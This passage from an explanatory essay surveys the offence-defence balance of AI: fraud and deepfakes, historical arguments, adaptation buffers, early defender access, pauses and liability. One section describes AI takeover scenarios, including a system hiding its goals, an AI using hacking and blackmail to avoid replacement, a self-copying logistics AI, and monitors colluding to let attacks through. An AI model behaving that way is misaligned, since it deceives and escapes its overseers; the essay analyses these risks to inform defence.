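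Part of the answer may be that fraud is growing where the rule doesn't apply. The PSR counted 6 percent fewer reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025. The consumer group Which? noted sharp rises in 2025 in international transfers and transfers within the same bank, neither of which the rule covers.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* argues that reimbursement is not stopping fraud and that online platforms should face stronger duties. Banks have a financial interest in sharing the cost of reimbursement, but the argument has merit. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases began on online platforms. Platforms can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sees it, whereas a bank usually can't intervene until the victim tries to pay.

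### Forged media in the 2026 midterms

A vote influenced by forged media cannot be reversed the way a bank can reverse some fraudulent payments. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and about 90 percent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some only used AI in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

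By 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Patchy labelling may mislead people. Pennycook and colleagues' *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

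A month after the election, no published study appears to have measured how these advertisements affected votes, and the amount spent on them is not evidence of influence. Older research suggests small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections, though few of those experiments tested television or online advertisements. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that a fake video of a political scandal deceived people about as often as the same false story in text or audio. Neither result rules out the possibility that a forgery released the night before a very close vote could change the outcome.

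### How people adapt, and what it costs

*Always Account for Adaptation*, a Substack essay, argues that forecasts of disaster often assume that society won't adapt. Early in 2020 its author expected COVID-19 to overwhelm hospitals across the West, but underestimated how drastically people would change their behaviour. The essay argues that people will also adapt to forged media, and will stop trusting videos from unknown sources once they know that AI can produce a convincing video of anything. People already cope with text, which has always been easy to fake, by asking who wrote it.

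A reader replied that many people have no idea how realistic AI has become. Fraud figures support this, at least for now. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78 percent did not know they were being cheated. Reported losses among people over 60 rose 59 percent that year, compared with 26 percent overall. Even people who learn to doubt a stranger's video may still trust a scammer who has spent weeks befriending them.

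Adaptation is also costly when it works, as the essay accepts. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that police beat a protester, and then a video of it appears. If a real beating would produce such a video half the time, and someone would forge one only 1 percent of the time if nothing had happened, you should now be about 85 percent sure. If forgery becomes so easy that the 1 percent rises to 25 percent, the same video should leave you only 18 percent sure. You are right to be sceptical, but if the beating did happen, you have lost most of the value of true evidence. (The figures are only an illustration.)

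Guilty people can exploit this doubt. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* and found that politicians could win back support by dismissing true reports of scandals as misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but not against video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so the tactic may now work against video too.

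The loss of trust will affect some people more than others. A newspaper can back a picture with its reputation and, increasingly, a digital signature, but a bystander who films a crime on a phone has no such reputation and may have good reason not to sign the recording.

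## Whether past adaptation is a guide to more capable AI

Boiler explosions, air raids, computer worms and deepfake fraud all did serious harm, but none overwhelmed the societies they struck. Some writers take this as a reason to expect that people will also cope with more capable AI. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that technology has rarely changed the balance between attack and defence, and that anyone who expects AI to do so needs strong evidence.

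### A record without a trend

Tabarrok (2023) bases *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* on three long records. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of the world's population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. Tabarrok still expects AI to transform the world, but more in the way the Industrial Revolution did than by letting small groups destroy whole countries.

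His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that favours one activity both helps and hurts the same people. In a later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds that defenders respond to prices, and that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets can afford to spend on stopping it. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, for example, a navy would pay for any protection that cost less than the carriers it would otherwise lose.

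Both explanations have gaps. In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Wei Dai pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered virus has nothing to defend. The argument from prices holds only if a working defence exists, there is time to install it, and the buyer bears most of the loss from an attack. The last condition often fails for unpatched servers, whose owners bear only part of the loss.

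### What a death rate leaves out

O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, finds the lack of a trend interesting but argues that deaths don't measure the offence-defence balance. The balance is between two opponents over a particular objective, while the global death rate adds up every war. Easier attack also need not mean more deaths, because the usual theory predicts more wars when attack is easy but longer wars when defence is strong, as in the trenches of the First World War. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) even argues that the historical record shows the opposite of the usual link between offensive advantage and war.

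The graph can also mislead because it uses a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase has the same height. A rise from 1 death per 100,000 people to 10 looks as large as a rise from 100 to 1,000, which adds a hundred times as many deaths. O'Keefe notes that conflicts killing more than 100 people per 100,000 do not appear before 1600 but appear several times a century afterwards. A reader replied that wars may have come to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the population but barely affected the global rate. This reply weakens the graph as evidence about weapons, but a growing number of countries fighting at once would also be worrying.

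O'Keefe's most important objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough to conquer or wipe out a weaker society. Many states have done this, and any later recovery of the balance did not help the victims.

Long records are also weak evidence about rare catastrophes. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year since 1945, there would still have been about a 45 percent chance of reaching 2025 without one. The record is also biased, because a large enough war might have left nobody to compile it. The pseudonymous writer gwern made this point in reply to Tabarrok, and added that fewer than ten governments have ever been able to consider building the most destructive nuclear weapons, which makes their restraint a very small sample.

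Tabarrok's evidence therefore gives reasonable grounds to doubt that each new technology will bring a surge of attacks by people with something to lose. It is much weaker evidence about the worst case, which is what worries people most about AI.

### Inventions that defence might never match

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, so if the urn contains a black one and we keep drawing, we will eventually reach it.

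Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it, and they could not have confiscated all the glass. Many cities would have burned. We escaped this because bombs happen to need materials that are very hard to make, but nobody knew in advance that they would.

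Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people have varied motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

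He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- Powerful states can cause devastation and have a reason to do it, for example because whoever strikes first wins.
- Many people each gain from an action that does slight harm, and the combined harm is ruinous.
- A technology carries a hidden risk, so that people cause a catastrophe by accident. Before the first atomic test, scientists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

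The danger from individuals depends on how many people have the ability. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction. If 30,000 people can build one, which is about Esvelt's estimate of how many could assemble a virus, the expected number of attackers is 0.03. If 100 million people can, it is 100. (The one in a million is only an illustration.)

Bostrom accepts that a defensive invention could end a period of vulnerability, but he sees no guarantee that one exists. There may be none for nuclear weapons, and decades of work on missile defence have not produced one. Without such an invention, the world would have to control what people do. He argues that general protection against easy mass destruction would need real-time surveillance of everyone, in some cases before anyone invents the dangerous technology. Narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored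 companies make all synthetic DNA, could reduce particular risks.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and critics have disputed both his urn metaphor and his remedy. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that inventions are not random draws, because each builds on others. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map would help with some risks, but it would also show attackers where to look. Esvelt fears that research identifying pandemic viruses will help attackers in this way.

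Ćirković also argues that the number of people who want mass destruction isn't fixed. Totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, so worldwide surveillance might create more of the people it was meant to catch. Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, rejects state surveillance as a remedy even assuming that black balls exist. These are good reasons to doubt Bostrom's remedy, but they don't show that defence will always be possible.

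### Ordinary resilience or limits on spread

Two positions from 2025 apply this disagreement to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. They point out that productivity figures barely reflected electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that this holds even if capabilities advance quickly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems.

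Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most protection against misuse outside the models. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can scan for suspicious messages whoever wrote them. They oppose most restrictions on who can have powerful AI, arguing that these would be hard to enforce, deny tools to defenders, and leave many applications dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses.

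Events in 2026 partly support them. For example, Mozilla used AI to help repair Firefox, and the NCSC judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. But slow adoption is less reassuring than it sounds, because it holds back defenders more than attackers. Criminals need nobody's approval to use AI agents, and by autumn many were using them while software maintainers were still struggling with a backlog of repairs.

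Hendrycks and colleagues think AI often favours the attacker, particularly in biology and critical infrastructure. Cures take longer to develop than pathogens take to spread. Power and water companies may leave software unpatched for years because they cannot interrupt the service, because other equipment needs the old version, or because the developer has gone out of business. They do not think all AI favours the attacker, however. They would let technology that favours defence spread widely, and restrict access only to technology that favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

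Their account of slow patching has held up well, since many PHP servers stayed exposed after the fixes came out. Their fear that attackers would use such openings for mass break-ins has less support so far, because those break-ins did not follow. AI may also be less useful for attacking infrastructure than ordinary software, at least for now. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity*, Anthropic's model was strongest on widely used code and weakest on old, custom-built and industrial systems, and it stalled in a British government test on a simulated industrial network. The article also warns that an attacker who knows a particular plant could supply what the model lacks.

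Biology provides much less evidence for testing the claim. The laboratory trial with novices used models that are now out of date, and one year without an incident is little evidence about the risk of a rare event.

The two sides differ most over what happens if AI begins to improve itself. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that would overturn Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI can do. That period has barely begun, so the events of 2026 could not settle the question.

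The two groups later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). They agreed that the normal-technology view would have failed if, within a decade, someone deployed AI that matched top humans at virtually everything. They also expected the world of early 2029 to look much like that of 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. AI has already moved faster than that in mathematics, where it proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The forecast was clearly wrong about capabilities, but not about adoption, since a proof does not require hospitals or power companies to change how they work.

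### When the attacker is an AI system

An AI system might also attack in pursuit of its own goals. Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI systems that do what their owners intend could stop such an attack in two scenarios. In the first, a system hides its goals while companies and governments come to depend on it, then strikes everywhere at once. In the second, a less capable system attacks early, perhaps through mass hacking and blackmail, because its developers are about to replace it.

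The defending systems would have to obey the law, while the attacker could break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people. A private security company's AI could do little outside its clients' computers, a police AI could act only within its territory and only after a crime, and a military AI that acted abroad might start a war. The defenders would have some advantages, including legal access to money and the cooperation of the authorities, but Otto and SammyDMartin do not know whether these would be enough.

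They also state a "single domain theorem", which says that an attacker defeats the whole defence if it can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is close to true by definition, so the important question is how many such domains exist. If there are five, and the defence has an independent 95 percent chance of holding in each, the chance that it holds in all five is about 77 percent. Otto and SammyDMartin judge biology strongly offence-dominant and cybersecurity moderately so, though they call their estimates speculative.

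Several imperfect layers of defence could still stop an attack within each domain. In one invented example, a logistics AI passes its safety tests and then secretly copies itself onto other systems. Separate monitors detect unusual network traffic and computing use, and people disconnect the AI before it can do more. The example illustrates how layered defence might work, but it is not evidence of how often it would succeed.

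Tabarrok's main reason for expecting stability may not apply to more capable AI. O'Keefe gives the example of an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need enormous defences just to survive, but an AI that no longer depended on human labour would need none. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations would not give an AI important powers until it had proved reliable in less important work, and that defences against human attackers would also work against AI. Their first point is weak if an AI behaves well only until it has power. In the joint statement, they agreed that AI systems would continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss.

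The defending systems could have the same problem. Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three. But if all three use the same model, and there is a 2 percent chance that this model would deliberately let an attack through, the chance of an attack getting past all three rises to about 2.1 percent. Adding more copies of the monitor would barely help. Monitors built on different models would help more, as long as they did not cooperate with one another or with the attacker.

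Unreliable defenders also force a choice between speed and safety. The joint statement in Asterisk recommends treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and keeping current systems from controlling critical infrastructure on their own. This limits the damage an unreliable defender could do, but people then have to approve the most important responses, and a fast attacker may act before they do.

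### Less time to respond

A general speed-up can favour attackers even if attack and defence improve at the same rate. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, a commenter called finm observed that this could happen if part of the defence has a fixed delay, such as the time people take to decide.

Suppose a new method of attack appears every 24 months and society takes 12 months to answer each one. On average, half a method is unanswered at any time (12 divided by 24). If everything becomes ten times as fast, methods appear every 2.4 months, answers take 1.2 months, and the average stays the same. But suppose 6 of the original 12 months went on technical work, which speeds up, and 6 on passing laws, finding money and training people, which does not. Each answer now takes 6.6 months, and the average number of unanswered methods rises to 2.75. (The figures are only an illustration.)

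Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of AI that does AI research by itself and speeds it up tenfold, fitting a decade of development into a year. At that pace, almost two years of progress at the old rate would happen in the ten weeks PHP's developers took to make their repair, and 280 years of progress in the 28 years Congress took to pass an effective steamboat law. Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence that institutions change slowly is worrying here, because it suggests that the institutional part of the response would not speed up much.

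Forecasts for cybersecurity depend on whether the speed-up ends. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, think a few years of constant hacks may come before continuous patching becomes normal. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, warns that a single round of improvements will fail if attacks keep growing exponentially, because defenders will have to raise spending at the same rate. He hopes AI-driven defences will eventually create a new equilibrium.

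Defences that need no new decision for each threat would help most. Air filters work against viruses nobody has identified, and memory-safe languages prevent flaws nobody has looked for. If such measures already stopped four in five new methods of attack, the average number of unanswered methods in the example would fall from 2.75 to 0.55, almost back to where it began. But people would have to install these defences while institutions still had years to act.

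## Ways to give defenders a head start

People often install defences too late, partly because whoever pays for one gets only some of the benefit. Governments, AI companies and donors have tried to correct this by putting defences in place sooner, letting defenders use powerful AI first, and slowing AI down.

### Protective technologies first

Banning a technology that many people want is very hard, but people can sometimes influence what arrives before it. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Nielsen (2024) traces the idea's name, differential technological development, to Bostrom's paper.

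Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, suggested that governments and donors favour safety technologies, defensive technologies and low-risk substitutes when deciding which research to fund. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives an example of each: locks that make a nuclear weapon harder to misuse, seat belts that limit the harm from a crash, and clean energy that replaces fossil fuels.

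Solar power also shows how early spending can speed up a technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so early buyers made panels cheaper for later ones. If germicidal lamps followed the same curve, ten doublings would cut their price by almost 90 percent.

Cryptographers, for example, are replacing most of the encryption now in use because a large quantum computer could break it, even though no one has built one yet. NIST published the first three new standards in August 2024. The replacement has to start early because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. If a message must stay secret for ten years and the switch takes eight, the switch has to start 18 years before such a computer exists.

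Cryptographers had an unusually easy case, because they knew exactly what the threat was and the new encryption is of little use for attacking anyone. But often nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that did not reflect radar. Military censors let him publish, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in the stealth bomber project.

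Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and influence its timing. Sandberg expects the approach to work best for simple technologies that act directly on a problem and less well for general-purpose ones. He also sees an advantage over bans, because one willing funder may be enough to get a protective technology built, while a ban can fail if one country or company ignores it.

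### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience in 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin's version, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", adds the condition that defences should not require people to hand more control to a central authority.

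Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, gives two reasons for the condition. Where attack is easy, someone can offer to protect everyone and then stay in charge permanently. Central authorities also make mistakes that affect everyone, such as the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 spread through the air. A classroom air filter meets the condition, but constant mass surveillance does not. Buterin's examples of work already under way include open-source vaccines and Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add context to misleading posts.

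One weakness is that a technology can strengthen one defender while exposing another, as Countryland's border walls did. Buterin was more troubled by an objection from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if AI overtakes humans within a few years, there may not be time to build all these defences, so someone also has to slow the dangerous technology. He accepted much of this and added two measures to restrain AI itself: legal liability and an emergency cut in computing power.

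### Tools that help both sides

An AI model that finds software flaws is hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Bostrom called advances that help attack and defence equally "neutral", unless a responsible country makes them first. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, though, an equal improvement can help attackers when both sides have found few flaws and help defenders when they have found most of them.

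Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six factors that affect which use dominates:

- what the system can do
- who can use it
- how easily people can adapt it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the society around it

Each factor in Corsi and colleagues' list can help attackers or defenders. An open-weight model lets a small security firm build a tool for hospitals, but also lets a criminal remove the safeguards. Corsi and colleagues think attackers often start with an advantage, because using an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The list doesn't weight the factors, so readers cannot use it to predict which side a particular model will help. It is still useful for policy, because a developer has at least some control over access, adaptability, release and safeguards,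 even when the underlying capability is the same for everyone.

Giving defenders early access can also make a neutral tool more useful for defence. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a new AI model lets each side independently find 50 of them. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers may have 50 usable flaws until the defenders' fixes reach users, and about 25 afterwards. If defenders get the model early enough to get their fixes to users first, attackers never have more than about 25. That number would be smaller if both sides tended to find the same flaws, as Simecek and colleagues' test suggests they partly would. A head start is therefore most valuable when defenders use the same model that attackers will have later.

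### The adaptation buffer

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this head start an adaptation buffer, meaning the time between a capability first appearing in a few frontier models and becoming widely available.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is usually a gap between the first developers to reach a capability and the rest. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard, so more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train even better models, which they call the performance effect. The leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The gap can close if performance reaches a ceiling, because others can then catch up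 while the leaders can't improve further.

The cost of training alone would give defenders plenty of time. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in 22 months and $100,000 in a little over five years.

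But most attackers don't need to train a model. They can download an open-weight one, steal one or pay for access, so the buffer depends largely on when a big developer releases a comparable model. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, its estimates ranged from 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The best open-weight models are still some months behind in late 2026. These estimates mostly reflect general tests, so the gap in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter.

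For the buffer to be long enough to protect people from a software flaw,

buffer > time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix

PHP2Shell gives a rough estimate of the right-hand side. Calif reported the flaw 12 days after starting its audit, and the patch followed 71 days later. If users then took 43 days to install it, Verizon's median for flaws already under attack, the whole process would take 126 days, or about four months. That is longer than a three-month buffer, and because 43 days is a median, half of the fixes would still be unfinished at that point.

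Many other defences need longer:

| Defence | Time needed | Ready within 3 months? | Ready within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP patch, from start of audit to typical installation | About 4 months | No | Yes |
| US policy on DNA screening, from announcement to effect | About 11 months | No | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccines, from genome to a first dose for half the world | About 21 months | No | No |
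| Android's memory-safe code, from the start to a fall of over three-quarters in memory-safety flaws | About 5 years | No | No |

The calculation for PHP also treats each flaw separately, but maintainers have to handle thousands at once. At the September and October pace of about 100 patches a month, clearing Project Glasswing's backlog would take more than three years.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait before releasing the weights of a model with new dangerous capabilities, and researchers can get better at forecasting those capabilities. A forecast can give hospitals time to hire staff and replace old machines, although it cannot reveal a flaw that only the new model can find. Forecasting may be getting harder, though. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

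Toner opposes indefinite efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading. She compares AI to an imaginary bomb that needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though uranium was scarce and could be tracked.

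Supporters of stricter controls can reply that one successful biological attack might kill millions, so a buffer that is slightly too short could be disastrous. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict capabilities that strongly favour attack. These positions overlap, since even a temporary restriction gives defenders more time.

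The buffer helps only if people act during it. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, and suggested DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring as possible responses. Well over a year later, the American screening policy still has not taken effect, and no government appears to have bought respirators for most of its essential workers.

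### Letting defenders go first

A developer can create a buffer by giving a new model to selected defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and at launch it promised participants up to $100 million in credits for its models. OpenAI has a similar programme, through which Calif audited PHP. Results so far show that early access helps defenders find flaws, but that they fix most of them much more slowly than they find them.

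Developers have good reason to start with companies whose software millions of people use, since one repair can protect all those users. But this leaves out most small firms, many countries, and organisations that depend on unusual software, such as a water company with a custom-built control system.

Admitting more defenders raises the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each participant independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the model or its findings, the chance of at least one leak is 11 percent with 12 participants and 39 percent with 50. PHP's developers lost secrecy two days before the planned release. Verifying customers' identities would let a developer admit more people than a short list of partners, but the NCSC found attackers using illicitly resold access, so the developer would also need continuous monitoring.

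Anthropic and OpenAI currently decide who gets early access to their own models. Some of the applicants may be their customers or competitors, so outsiders have reason to want published criteria. A government could choose instead, but that also has problems. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

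Thirty days is enough to run tests and warn the operators of important systems, but it is only about a quarter of the 126 days in the PHP example. Outsiders cannot tell how the government has used the time. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### Pausing development

Developers can also delay developing a dangerous capability. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Smaller-scale research would continue.

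The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of a six-week delay by Anthropic in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Competition is one likely reason the effect is so small. If Anthropic would otherwise have reached a capability three days before its nearest rival, a six-week delay would postpone the capability's first appearance by only three days.

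That estimate covers only the training delay. Better security could make a larger difference, because the theft of a model would end the adaptation buffer immediately. Amodei also said that Anthropic would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This could keep a new capability away from attackers for longer while selected defenders use it. A pause in training delays the new model for defenders too, so it mainly helps with defences that don't depend on that model, such as installing air filters or clearing an existing backlog of repairs.

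A pause would last longer if every leading developer joined it. Pilz and colleagues discuss a proposal for companies to stop together when one of them finds a capability too dangerous. They think it would probably work only while few developers could build a model with that capability, because more could do so as costs fell.

Buterin proposes a more forceful version for emergencies. Governments would prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could contain a component that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a new approval each week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

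One or two years would be long enough for several of the defences in the table. But chips already in use lack the component, and governments might exempt their armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster. Elsewhere in the essay, he warns that whoever cheats on a slowdown will get ahead. A pause this deep would also stop much of the AI that defenders use. Buterin argues that people work much harder in an emergency, so even one year could be extremely valuable. The system would also do little harm to developers when no pause was in force.

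### Paying for defence

Public and philanthropic money can pay for defences that protect people other than the buyer. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money between the two. Anthropic's $35 million open-source security fund addresses the immediate problem more directly. There is little public evidence yet of how much harm any of this funding has prevented.

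Donors who fund more scanning may only add to the maintainers' backlog, while paying staff to review and install fixes would shorten the slowest stages. Another option is to make organisations bear more of the losses they could prevent, as the British fraud rule did with banks. The rule covered every bank and did not depend on donors.

Insurers can do something similar by charging less to companies that patch quickly and keep good backups, much as Hartford rewarded factories that maintained their boilers. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* also suggests insurance as a remedy for victims of AI-assisted phishing.

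Large cyberattacks are harder to insure against than boiler explosions, however, because one flaw can affect thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent annual chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and almost never more than $140 million. If one worm hits every client, the insurer owes $10 billion. After the 2017 NotPetya attack, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck's $1.4 billion claim, arguing that the attack was an act of war. American courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. Governments may therefore have to cover the largest losses, in return for minimum standards of security.

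Liability gives the maker or operator of a product a reason to prevent harm even without insurance. Buterin prefers it to detailed rules, which can quickly become outdated. For example, a Californian bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Shortly afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin would hold users liable first, then the companies that offer or develop AI, since many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause catastrophic harm.

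That last rule would give owners a strong reason to secure their machines, but it could ruin a small hospital whose scanner only the manufacturer can update. A fairer version would put the cost on whoever could have fixed the flaw. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive moves in this direction. For products put on the market after 9 December 2026, it makes manufacturers liable for certain harms from defective software, including some caused by missing security updates. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers don't have to fear being sued. It covers only harm to individuals, so a business that loses money in a hack generally cannot claim under it.

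Liability is weakest against the worst disasters. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid that risk. Buterin also points out that courts may have no power over military projects.
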